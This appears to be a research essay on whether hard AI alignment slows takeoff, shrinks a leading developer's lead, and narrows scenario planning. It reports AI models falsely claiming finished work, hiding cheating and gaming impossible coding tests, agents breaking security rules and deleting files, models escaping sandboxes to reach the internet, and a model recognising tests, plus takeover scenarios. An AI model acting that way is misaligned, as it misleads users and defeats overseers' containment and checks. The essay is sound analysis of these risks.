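Hard alignment could slow takeoff even if AI never refuses to help, because misaligned AI may be bad at research. Greenblatt describes this problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mostly on his use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often skipped the harder parts of large tasks, reported that they had finished, and played down any problems.

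Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that the program could stop partway through. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The tests all passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. When he told the model to remove the old versions, it did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest. In another project, a model that was merging several solutions didn't point out that one of them relied on blatant cheating, though it knew this and told him as soon as he asked.

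Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade, and he doesn't think they were pursuing a secret plan. He tried checklists, separate AI reviewers and a system that started a new AI to finish what an earlier one had skipped. These measures solved roughly 80% of one problem and half of another, but they slowed the work, and he had to tailor them to each problem. The reviewers sometimes accepted the misleading reports too.

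All of this wastes effort, so it should slow AI research, but it may slow safety research more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its score on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what happens, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence.

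Greenblatt thinks the misalignment he sees currently hurts safety research only slightly more than capability research, but he expects the difference to grow. Suppose misalignment wastes 20% of the work on capabilities and 50% of the work on alignment, and each project would otherwise take 12 months. The capability project then takes 15 months and the alignment project takes 24. Takeoff is slower, but alignment research finishes nine months after AI has become highly capable. Hard alignment can therefore slow takeoff while making it more dangerous.

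In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith takes some comfort in capability researchers facing these problems too. Models cheat on the coding tasks that capability research depends on. A model could also flatter its developers with a plan for advanced AI that fits their mistaken ideas and therefore fails. Such problems slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so companies have a strong reason to fix them. They have the same reason in biology, business strategy and any other field where they want AI to do work that is hard to grade.

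This is reassuring only to the extent that the fixes would also work for alignment. Carlsmith divides work into the kind people can judge by a number, ordinary science that they can check with experiments or proofs, and conceptual work that they can judge only by thinking about it. Capability research has a lot of the first kind and some of the second, while parts of alignment are conceptual. A company might therefore automate capability research by concentrating on what it can measure, while its AI remains poor at the conceptual parts of alignment.

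Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that, within a year, the faults he described would be greatly reduced in work like his, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. But he thought similar faults would very likely remain in work that even experts find hard to judge. If he is right, misalignment will slow capability research for a while and alignment research for longer.

Companies can also accept quite unreliable AI in capability research because they can usually recover from its mistakes. If a cheating AI ruins a training run, the company loses time and money and tries again. Carlsmith points out that a similar mistake in an argument for an AI's safety might not leave anyone a second chance. Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that today's misalignment slows AI research but doesn't stop it.

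### Does safety limit adoption?

Customers and regulators are often less tolerant of errors than AI companies are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think safety already strictly limits how fast people adopt AI for high-stakes work.

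Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistics or machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to the difficulty of testing more complex models for every situation that might arise.

One of their cases is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made the tool look accurate on old records but didn't help it warn doctors about patients they hadn't yet diagnosed.

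They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, an AI that learned to play chess better than any human. Both improved through repeated practice. AlphaZero needed a few hours because losing a game does no harm, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next.

These cases support the claim that safety slows adoption, but they don't show that alignment does. The sepsis tool's developers made a mistake with their data, and the cars had to learn to handle unusual roads. Knowing how to give superintelligent AI the right goals would have done little to solve either problem.

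Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, is a recent example. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company said nobody was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

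Waymo's own safety data show fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, but the company still faced an investigation after its cars failed in an obvious way. The problem was reliability, meaning how consistently the AI does its job, rather than the cars' goals. A car can have the goal of driving safely and still mishandle a stopped bus.

Alignment will probably matter more for the adoption of AI agents that act for their users over long periods. Greenblatt mentions models that use passwords they shouldn't, delete files or break security rules to finish a task. A bank has good reason not to give such an agent access to its payment system, however skilled it is. The agent is both unreliable and misaligned, because it pursues its task in a way its user would not accept.

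Even then, the pace of organisational change, rather than alignment, may limit adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around AI, making AI trustworthy could take ten years instead of five without delaying adoption, provided the hospital can reorganise in the meantime.

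### What slow adoption says about takeoff

The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work and that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how gradually jobs will change by 2035. It argues that this slowness is evidence about institutions rather than about AI, and that AI could spread gradually and still change human life more than any earlier technology.

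The post's main example of fast adoption is programming. Some companies now write very little code by hand, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. Programmers can test whether code works and can usually undo mistakes. So programming fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the consequences of errors limit adoption, although it undermines their view that building useful applications will remain slow.

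This matters a lot for takeoff speed, because AI companies do most of their research by writing code and running experiments, and they don't need approval from institutions like hospitals or highway authorities to use AI internally. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set this aside, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use in the world rather than its development. But a company whose AI rapidly improves itself could become very powerful before many others had adopted its products. Cautious customers would slow that company only by reducing its revenue.

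### Misalignment that looks like success

Hospitals, regulators and developers respond to failures they can see. OpenAI, for example, paused work on its most capable models after one gained limited internet access in September 2026. But people have no reason to slow down if an AI hides its failures or makes them look like successes.

Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in a plan that many AI developers favour, in which each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next. If the researchers know they have failed to find a solution, they have a reason to stop. If their research contains errors that nobody notices, they release a misaligned model believing it is safe. Alignment is equally hard in both cases, but it slows progress only when the researchers know they have failed.

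Hidden errors can arise even if the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging the research. When people train AI on their own judgements of its work, they remove the mistakes they can recognise, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones they miss. AI may also make kinds of mistakes people wouldn't think to look for, and it can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Studies that are each sound can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same unproven theory of how AI behaves. Suppose a company initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 50%, and each paper doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. If they overlap so much that all ten provide only as much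 evidence as one, it is 1 in 3. A company that mistook overlapping papers for independent ones would go ahead with a model it should have held back.

The same problem weakens Salib's argument. An AI would stop worrying about its successor once it believed it had solved alignment, even if it hadn't. Salib considers AI that doesn't see the danger and AI that has really solved alignment, but an AI could also see the danger and trust a faulty solution. The harder alignment is, the more chances an AI has to make this mistake. If AI researchers are as prone to overrate their own work as Greenblatt found, the stall Salib predicts could end long before alignment is solved.

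Hidden failures could mislead customers in a similar way. Suppose that when alignment is easy, AI fails in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and customers notice both failures. When alignment is hard, AI fails in 10 of every 1,000, but companies have trained away most of the obvious failures and customers notice only 1. Customers would then adopt AI faster when alignment is hard, at least until the hidden failures caused visible harm.

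In Greenblatt's experience, AI has been improving faster at making its work look good than at doing the work well, and this trend worries him. He calls one possible future "Slopolis", where very capable AI produces sloppy but impressive-looking work in any field that is hard to check. Companies have the strongest incentive to fix the faults that customers notice, which could speed up adoption and leave the worst alignment problems unsolved.

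Many failures are still easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. Because the tasks were impossible, testers knew immediately that any report of success was false. They can't judge an AI's claim of progress on a real research problem so easily.

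### When does "hard means slow" hold?

For self-improvement, Salib's version requires an AI that cares about what happens after its developers replace it and has no safer way to become more capable. The AI must also do better by refusing to build a successor than by risking one, recognise that it hasn't solved alignment, and be able to resist retraining. An AI that met all these conditions would already be hard for its developers to control. The version based on poor research requires only that misalignment damages capability research in ways developers can't easily fix. This is probably true to a small extent now and could become less true as companies improve their training.

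If hard alignment slowed takeoff only slightly, the correlation between the two would be weak. Suppose alignment has an even chance of being hard, and takeoff would be fast half the time if alignment had no effect on it. If hard alignment slows one in ten takeoffs that would otherwise be fast, the chance of fast takeoff is 45% when alignment is hard and 50% when it is easy, and the correlation between fast takeoff and hard alignment is about −0.05. If hard alignment slows half of them, the chances are 25% and 50%, and the correlation is −0.26. The obstacles to Salib's argument make the weaker correlation more plausible, unless AI becomes much better at resisting its developers.

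Hard alignment slows the adoption of AI if failures are visible and damaging, and if the people who would be harmed can refuse to use it. They must also be waiting for better alignment, rather than for better reliability or a reorganised workplace. An agent that handles a bank's payments could easily meet these conditions, while a tool that drafts code for a programmer to test mostly doesn't.

The link between hard alignment and slow takeoff is therefore stronger if the definition of takeoff speed includes adoption. Christiano defines takeoff speed by how fast the world economy grows, so banks and hospitals that are cautious about using AI make takeoff slower. If the definition leaves adoption out, their caution has little effect, and AI could become superintelligent while most potential customers are still deciding whether to trust it.

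## Does hard alignment use up the leader's lead?

Hard alignment uses up a lead only if the leading developer chooses to delay for safety work. The harder alignment is, the more of its lead a careful developer loses this way. A careless developer keeps its lead, and may have gained it by skipping safety work that its rivals did. AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, but mostly to improve security and prevent misuse, so these cases are weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

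A developer with a six-month lead can stop improving its AI for up to six months before a rival catches up. If making the AI safe takes two months, the developer has four months left, and if it takes five, it has one. If it takes nine, the developer has to go ahead with AI it doesn't trust or let someone else go first. Harder alignment uses up more of the lead but doesn't change how large the lead was at the start.

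### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

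Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.4, which is also an expected payoff of 0.2. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety,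 but it would gain if the leader chose a higher safety level.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases risk, because each team is more likely to have a close rival. More information about capabilities also tends to increase risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that makes sense on average. When enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability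 and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

The model has no separate setting for alignment difficulty, but it is easy to add one by changing how much capability a team gives up for complete safety. In the original model this amount is always 1. The next table shows what happens with other amounts when the leader is 0.5 ahead, enmity is 1 and every team's capability is public.

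| Cost of complete safety | Lead spent | Lead left | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |

Harder alignment uses up more of the lead until none remains. After that, the leader spends no additional time on safety, and any further difficulty makes disaster more likely. Leaders therefore spend the same amount of time on safety in each of the last three rows, even though the risk of disaster rises.

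### The leader may be ahead because it skimped

In every version of the original model, the most capable team wins, because all the teams care equally about winning and about avoiding disaster and so differ only in capability. Real developers also differ in how careful they are, and a less careful one can get ahead of a more capable rival. This effect gets stronger as alignment gets harder, because skipping the safety work then saves more time.

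Suppose two developers would each finish at a random time within the same 12 months without safety work, and only one of them does that work. If the work takes one month, the other developer finishes first 58% of the time. That rises to 88% if the work takes six months, and the average gap between the two developers grows from 4.1 months to 6.5.

Hard alignment therefore goes with smaller leads when the leader does the safety work (the budget argument) and with larger leads when its followers do (the selection effect), because safety work slows whichever developer does it. Planners can't assume that a developer far ahead will use its extra time for safety, since one that got there by skimping on safety is the least likely to do so. If it did go back and do the six months of work it had skipped, its lead would shrink by six months.

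OpenAI's behaviour gives some support to the idea that competition makes developers less cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. It also reports that OpenAI later released its Astra model even though testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. The race model predicts this behaviour when safety would use up more than the leader's lead, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

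Anthropic is a counterexample so far. It presents itself as the more cautious company, yet it caught up with OpenAI and briefly passed it in November 2026. Either safety work doesn't yet slow a company down enough to determine who leads, or Anthropic has other strengths that make up for it.

### What a lead buys when research is fast

AI may speed up safety research during a takeoff, along with everything else, so a developer can do more safety work in a lead of the same length. The total is the length of the lead multiplied by the speed-up in safety research. A six-month lead at double speed allows 12 months of work at the normal pace, as does a 1.5-month lead at eight times the normal pace. A fast takeoff can therefore shorten the lead and still let a careful developer do as much safety work as a slower takeoff would.

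Working faster could let a leader do much more safety work before rivals catch up, if its lead doesn't shrink. A leader that stayed six months ahead while working at eight times the normal pace could do 48 months' worth of safety work. If alignment needed 24 months of work at the normal pace, this leader would use half its lead, while a developer with a 1.5-month lead and the same speed would finish only half the work before its lead ran out.

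The same calculation suggests that a leader should save its lead for later. If the leader uses six months of its lead before AI speeds up research, it gets six months of work. If it waits until research is eight times faster, it gets 12 months of work even if its lead has shrunk to 1.5 months. By then, though, its AI is more dangerous, and the leader has to trust that AI to do much of the research.

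Some safety work, such as a long experiment or an outside review, also takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose the leader needs 10 months of research that AI can speed up and one month of testing that it can't. At double speed, this takes 5 + 1 = 6 months, so a six-month lead is just enough. At eight times normal speed, it takes 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 months, so a 1.5-month lead is too short. Simply multiplying the lead by the speedup therefore makes fast takeoffs look safer than they are.

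It also assumes that AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Because alignment results are harder to check, safety research might go only four times faster while everything else goes eight times faster. In that case, 1.5 months would produce six months' worth of safety research instead of 12.

People who disagree about alignment difficulty therefore disagree about whether any existing lead is long enough. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) recounts Amodei's September 2026 argument that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even his shorter slowdown would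 use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or American developers extended their lead.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in the previous few months.

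This looks like a leader using up part of its lead, and Amodei described it that way. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But only part of the delay is for alignment. The other main purpose is to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, which a company would need to do even if alignment were easy. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, gave protection against theft as the reason for a delay of "more than a month".

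The six-week delay shows how long Anthropic is willing to wait before checking again, not how much work alignment needs. An extension in January would be better evidence that alignment is hard, but only if the company extends the delay because its alignment work is going badly, rather than to finish securing its computers.

Outsiders also can't check how much Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic faked a pause so publicly, someone would probably blow the whistle.

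Even if the delay is entirely real, it may hardly slow AI down. The AI Futures Project estimated with its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing research during the delay and can apply the results when pretraining starts. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

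The budget comparison counts a month of safety work as a month of lost lead, but Anthropic may have found a way to lose less. Its security staff get six extra weeks before the next model exists, while its capability research might fall behind by only a few days. This helps with a task like protecting the weights, which staff need to finish before there is a new model to steal. It helps much less with alignment research that needs years, because dangerous AI still arrives almost as soon as before.

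Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. This wait is shorter than a six-week delay, but it would recur with every such model. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same group's latest takeoff model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with the 14-day wait, and 126 days later with the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to consider. During each wait, researchers can continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

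### Holding back releases

Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect people trying to use AI for things like cyberattacks. The pause reduces its sales but doesn't directly slow its research. It is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because an AI that perfectly followed its user's intentions would still need filters against users with bad intentions.

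An earlier delay seems to have used up more of Anthropic's lead. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). That lead was in what customers could buy, and Anthropic may have been further ahead internally.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause is more closely connected to alignment. In late September 2026, it stopped training its most advanced models after an AI agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet got online and reached another company's chatbot. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a testing area and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If OpenAI could reliably train models not to do such things, a gap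 in its security would matter less.

When OpenAI resumed training in October, it had not solved that problem. It had fixed security flaws and cut off internet access, and it cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as reasons for doing so. OpenAI relied on better containment instead of better alignment, at least for now, so the short pause is a poor guide to how long alignment would take. Containment may get harder as models improve. OpenAI's own testing agents had found flaws in almost every service that its training systems still connected to.

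The pauses also show that how much lead a company can use up depends on which rival it is worried about. Anthropic had almost no lead over OpenAI. American companies have a much longer lead over China, but they share it. If one of them slows down alone, another American company overtakes it long before a Chinese one catches up. If they all slow down by similar amounts, none of them loses much ground to the others, but the American lead over China shrinks.

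### When safety work preserves a lead

Safety work can sometimes speed up research enough to make up for the time it takes. Rao (2026) summarizes this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The clearest examples involve fixing faults that also make AI worse at research, such as claiming to have finished work that it skipped. Suppose these faults waste 20% of a developer's research effort, and fixing them stops capability research for two months. Ten months after starting the fix, the developer will have made as much progress as it would have without it, and it will be ahead from then on. If takeoff finishes in six months, however, the developer never makes up the lost time. This kind of safety work therefore protects a lead better when takeoff is slow, unless a faster takeoff also shortens the time needed for the fix.

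Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being careful attracts people. He reports that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in that practice once they heard this. He calls this a "race to the top". If good researchers prefer careful employers, safety slows a leader down less than the race model assumes. But this would not help the leader keep its lead if rivals copied the practices, as Amodei wants, because they would then attract the same people. He also admits that being in front gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field.

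The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to know how much of the rise was related to safety.

Protecting weights is the safety measure most likely to preserve a lead over China. Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. If Anthropic's delay shortens that lead by three days, the delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of theft by at least about 1.4 percentage points. If it shortens the lead by the full six weeks, it has to reduce the chance by about 20 points. Securing the weights does not help Anthropic stay ahead of American rivals, because those companies were not going to steal the weights.

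Holding models back could have a similar effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, techniques and published ideas. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow.

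A release delay gives staff more time to test a finished model, but the company can keep building more capable ones in private. Slowing that work would require limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, and ChinaTalk predicts that American companies would lose much of their lead under those limits, though probably not all of it. Delaying releases would therefore preserve more of the lead than slowing development, but it would give less time for alignment research.

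Rules can also favour the leader or its followers, depending on whom they cover. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposed law, which would apply to the companies building the most advanced models and exempt smaller ones. The leader would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model for research. If the rule covered only models that advance the frontier, a follower could use a model just below the frontier immediately, and the leader would lose ground. Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. Those controls would slow Chinese followers, but American followers would still benefit from the leader's wait.

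## How much do correlations reduce the number of scenarios?

Moderate correlations only modestly reduce the effective number of scenarios. If lead size, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty each have two equally likely values and are independent, there are eight equally likely scenarios. If knowing takeoff speed lets a planner guess each of the other two correctly 80% of the time, the planner's overall uncertainty is the same as with 5.4 equally likely scenarios. Reducing that to three would require guesses that are right about 95% of the time, and the arguments for these correlations don't support a link that strong for any of them.

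### A strategy map with two axes

In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared governance strategies on a map with two axes, alignment difficulty and timelines, relying on correlations to keep the map simple. Timelines are forecasts of how soon AI will be able to fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, which they call transformative AI. Alignment difficulty runs from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are good enough. At levels 4 to 7, methods that are still experimental would work. At levels 8 to 10, alignment needs a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

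Martin, Bullock and Katzke choose between three strategies. Under Cooperative Development, governments regulate AI nationally and internationally, and trustworthy developers build defences before dangerous AI spreads. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a small group of allies races to build aligned AI first, in a project under government control. Under a Global Moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop the development of AI above a certain level of capability. In simplified form, their recommendations are:

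| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate alignment | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard alignment | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

They also lean towards a moratorium if transformative AI is extremely close (their example is 2027), even if alignment is easy. The map is for someone who starts out indifferent between the three strategies and thinks all are feasible.

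Takeoff speed and the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to cause destruction with AI compared with preventing it) also affect the choice. Martin, Bullock and Katzke explain how both correlate with the two axes, timelines and alignment difficulty, rather than giving them axes of their own. They expect longer timelines to go with slower takeoff, because a longer wait implies more gradual progress from today's AI. They expect harder alignment to favour offence, because unaligned AI is a bigger threat and reliable defensive AI is harder to build. They also expect shorter timelines to favour offence, because one attacker can use a weapon as soon as the technology is ready, while a whole society has to adopt a defence by legal and consensual means.

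The argument about takeoff speed depends on how takeoff is defined. Under one of the two definitions Martin, Bullock and Katzke give, takeoff starts when AI can't yet automate much of the economy, so a long climb to transformative AI is part of the takeoff and makes it slow. But if takeoff starts when AI reaches roughly human level at research, the climb comes before it and could be slow even if the takeoff is fast. Kokotajlo's point about computing power suggests that a longer climb goes with a faster takeoff, because developers will have more computing power when takeoff begins.

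Lead size gets onto the map only through takeoff speed. Martin, Bullock and Katzke expect large gaps between projects if takeoff is fast compared with catch-up, so longer timelines make a decisive strategic advantage less likely. A chain like this gets weaker with each step. If the timeline predicts takeoff speed 80% of the time, and takeoff speed predicts lead size 80% of the time, the timeline predicts lead size only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, assuming there is no other connection. (The 0.2 × 0.2 covers cases where both predictions fail and the errors cancel out.)

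Each cell of the map therefore contains several worlds. Part of the case for Cooperative Development on long timelines is that it works best in a slow takeoff. A world with a long timeline and a fast takeoff goes in the same cell, although the strategy lacks that advantage there.

### Do published scenarios cover fewer combinations?

If some combinations of variables were implausible, we might expect people to write scenarios about only a few combinations. In an earlier comparison, Clarke and Martin sorted seven well-known stories of AI takeover by three variables: whether capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and whether outer or inner alignment fails. Outer alignment fails when developers train the AI on the wrong objective. Inner alignment fails when the AI ends up with a goal other than the one they trained it on. Each variable has two values, so there are eight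 possible combinations.

| | Outer alignment failure | Inner alignment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump, one AI | Brain in a box | Brain in a box |
| Sudden jump, many AIs | Flash economy | None |
| No jump, one AI | Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage |
| No jump, many AIs | What failure looks like (part 1); Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web | What failure looks like (part 2) |

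The seven stories cover seven of the eight combinations, because two of them work with either kind of alignment failure. Several combine values that people often assume don't go together, as Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" story does. In Andrew Critch's "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, but slowly enough for their developers to share the advances, so no single system wins.

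A scenario in the empty cell would involve a sudden jump that produces many AIs with unintended goals, which doesn't seem impossible. In a follow-up, Clarke and Martin wrote four more scenarios by varying other features. In one, an AI not much more capable than its rivals takes over because it is very good at one thing, such as manipulating people.

The stories are also a poor guide to which variables are correlated, because they all end in takeover. As Clarke and Martin point out, a slow story needs a reason for people to keep using dangerous AI for years, usually strong competitive pressure, while a fast story doesn't. Suppose that fast takeoff and strong competitive pressure are independent, that each has a 50% chance, and that AI takes over if at least one of them is present. Competitive pressure is then strong in all the slow takeovers but in only half of the fast ones. Someone who read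 only the takeover stories would wrongly conclude that slow takeoff tends to come with strong competition.

### Deleting combinations that can't happen

General morphological analysis is a more systematic way to reduce a large set of scenarios. Ritchey (2015) explains the method in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. A group lists the important variables and a few possible values for each. In the next step, called cross-consistency assessment, the group checks whether each pair of values from different variables could occur together. If two values couldn't, the group deletes every scenario that contains both.

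Judging pairs of values is much less work than judging whole scenarios. One of Ritchey's models covers how well Swedish rescue services could handle accidents with hazardous materials. It has four variables with four values each and one with three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 scenarios but only 144 pairs. With nine variables of four values each, there are 262,144 scenarios and 576 pairs.

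A pair of values can be ruled out for different reasons. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter policy, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. In a Japanese model of disaster planning, the obstacle was practical, because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. The Swedish fire chiefs also rejected combinations that were possible but unwise, such as giving specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it.

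When both variables run from low to high, the deleted pairs tend to be in the two opposite corners of the grid where one variable is very high and the other very low. The remaining pairs form a diagonal band, which is how a strong correlation looks when each pair can only be possible or impossible.

Ritchey writes in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that the method typically removes 90% or even 99% of the scenarios. But Ritchey also notes that models of the long-term future often keep a large share of their scenarios, because it is hard to rule out what might happen decades from now. Scenarios for advanced AI are hard to rule out even on short timelines, since nobody has seen a takeoff.

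If lead size, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty each have two values, there are eight scenarios and 12 pairs of values to judge. If a planner decides that a fast takeoff can't occur with a small lead, two of the eight scenarios disappear. Ruling out a slow takeoff with a large lead removes two more. If the planner also rules out fast takeoff with easy alignment and slow takeoff with hard alignment, only two scenarios are left: fast takeoff with a large lead and hard alignment, and slow takeoff with a small lead and easy alignment. Ruling out all four pairs assumes that faster takeoff always comes with a larger lead and harder alignment, when these are only tendencies.

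*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the signs of technology that distant observers might see on a future Earth, used the method on a similarly small problem. It rated the consistency of 20 pairs of economic, political and social conditions from 0 to 3. A language model supplied arguments, but people made the decisions. The study deleted eight pairs, which left three scenarios. Three variables can produce 20 pairs only if two of them have two values and the other has four, so there were originally 16 scenarios. The reduction was large partly because the study deleted pairs with "low consistency" as well as those with none.

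### Four futures from 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of this method on AI. They chose 14 variables, including takeoff speed, how widely AI spreads and which safety techniques work. Each has three or four values, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They ended up with four futures:

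- In "Balancing Act", takeoff is slow and AI is decentralised.
- In "Accelerating Change", takeoff is moderate and several powerful blocs compete.
- In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", advanced AI emerges unexpectedly from a widely distributed network.
- In "Emergence", takeoff is fast and AI is centralised.

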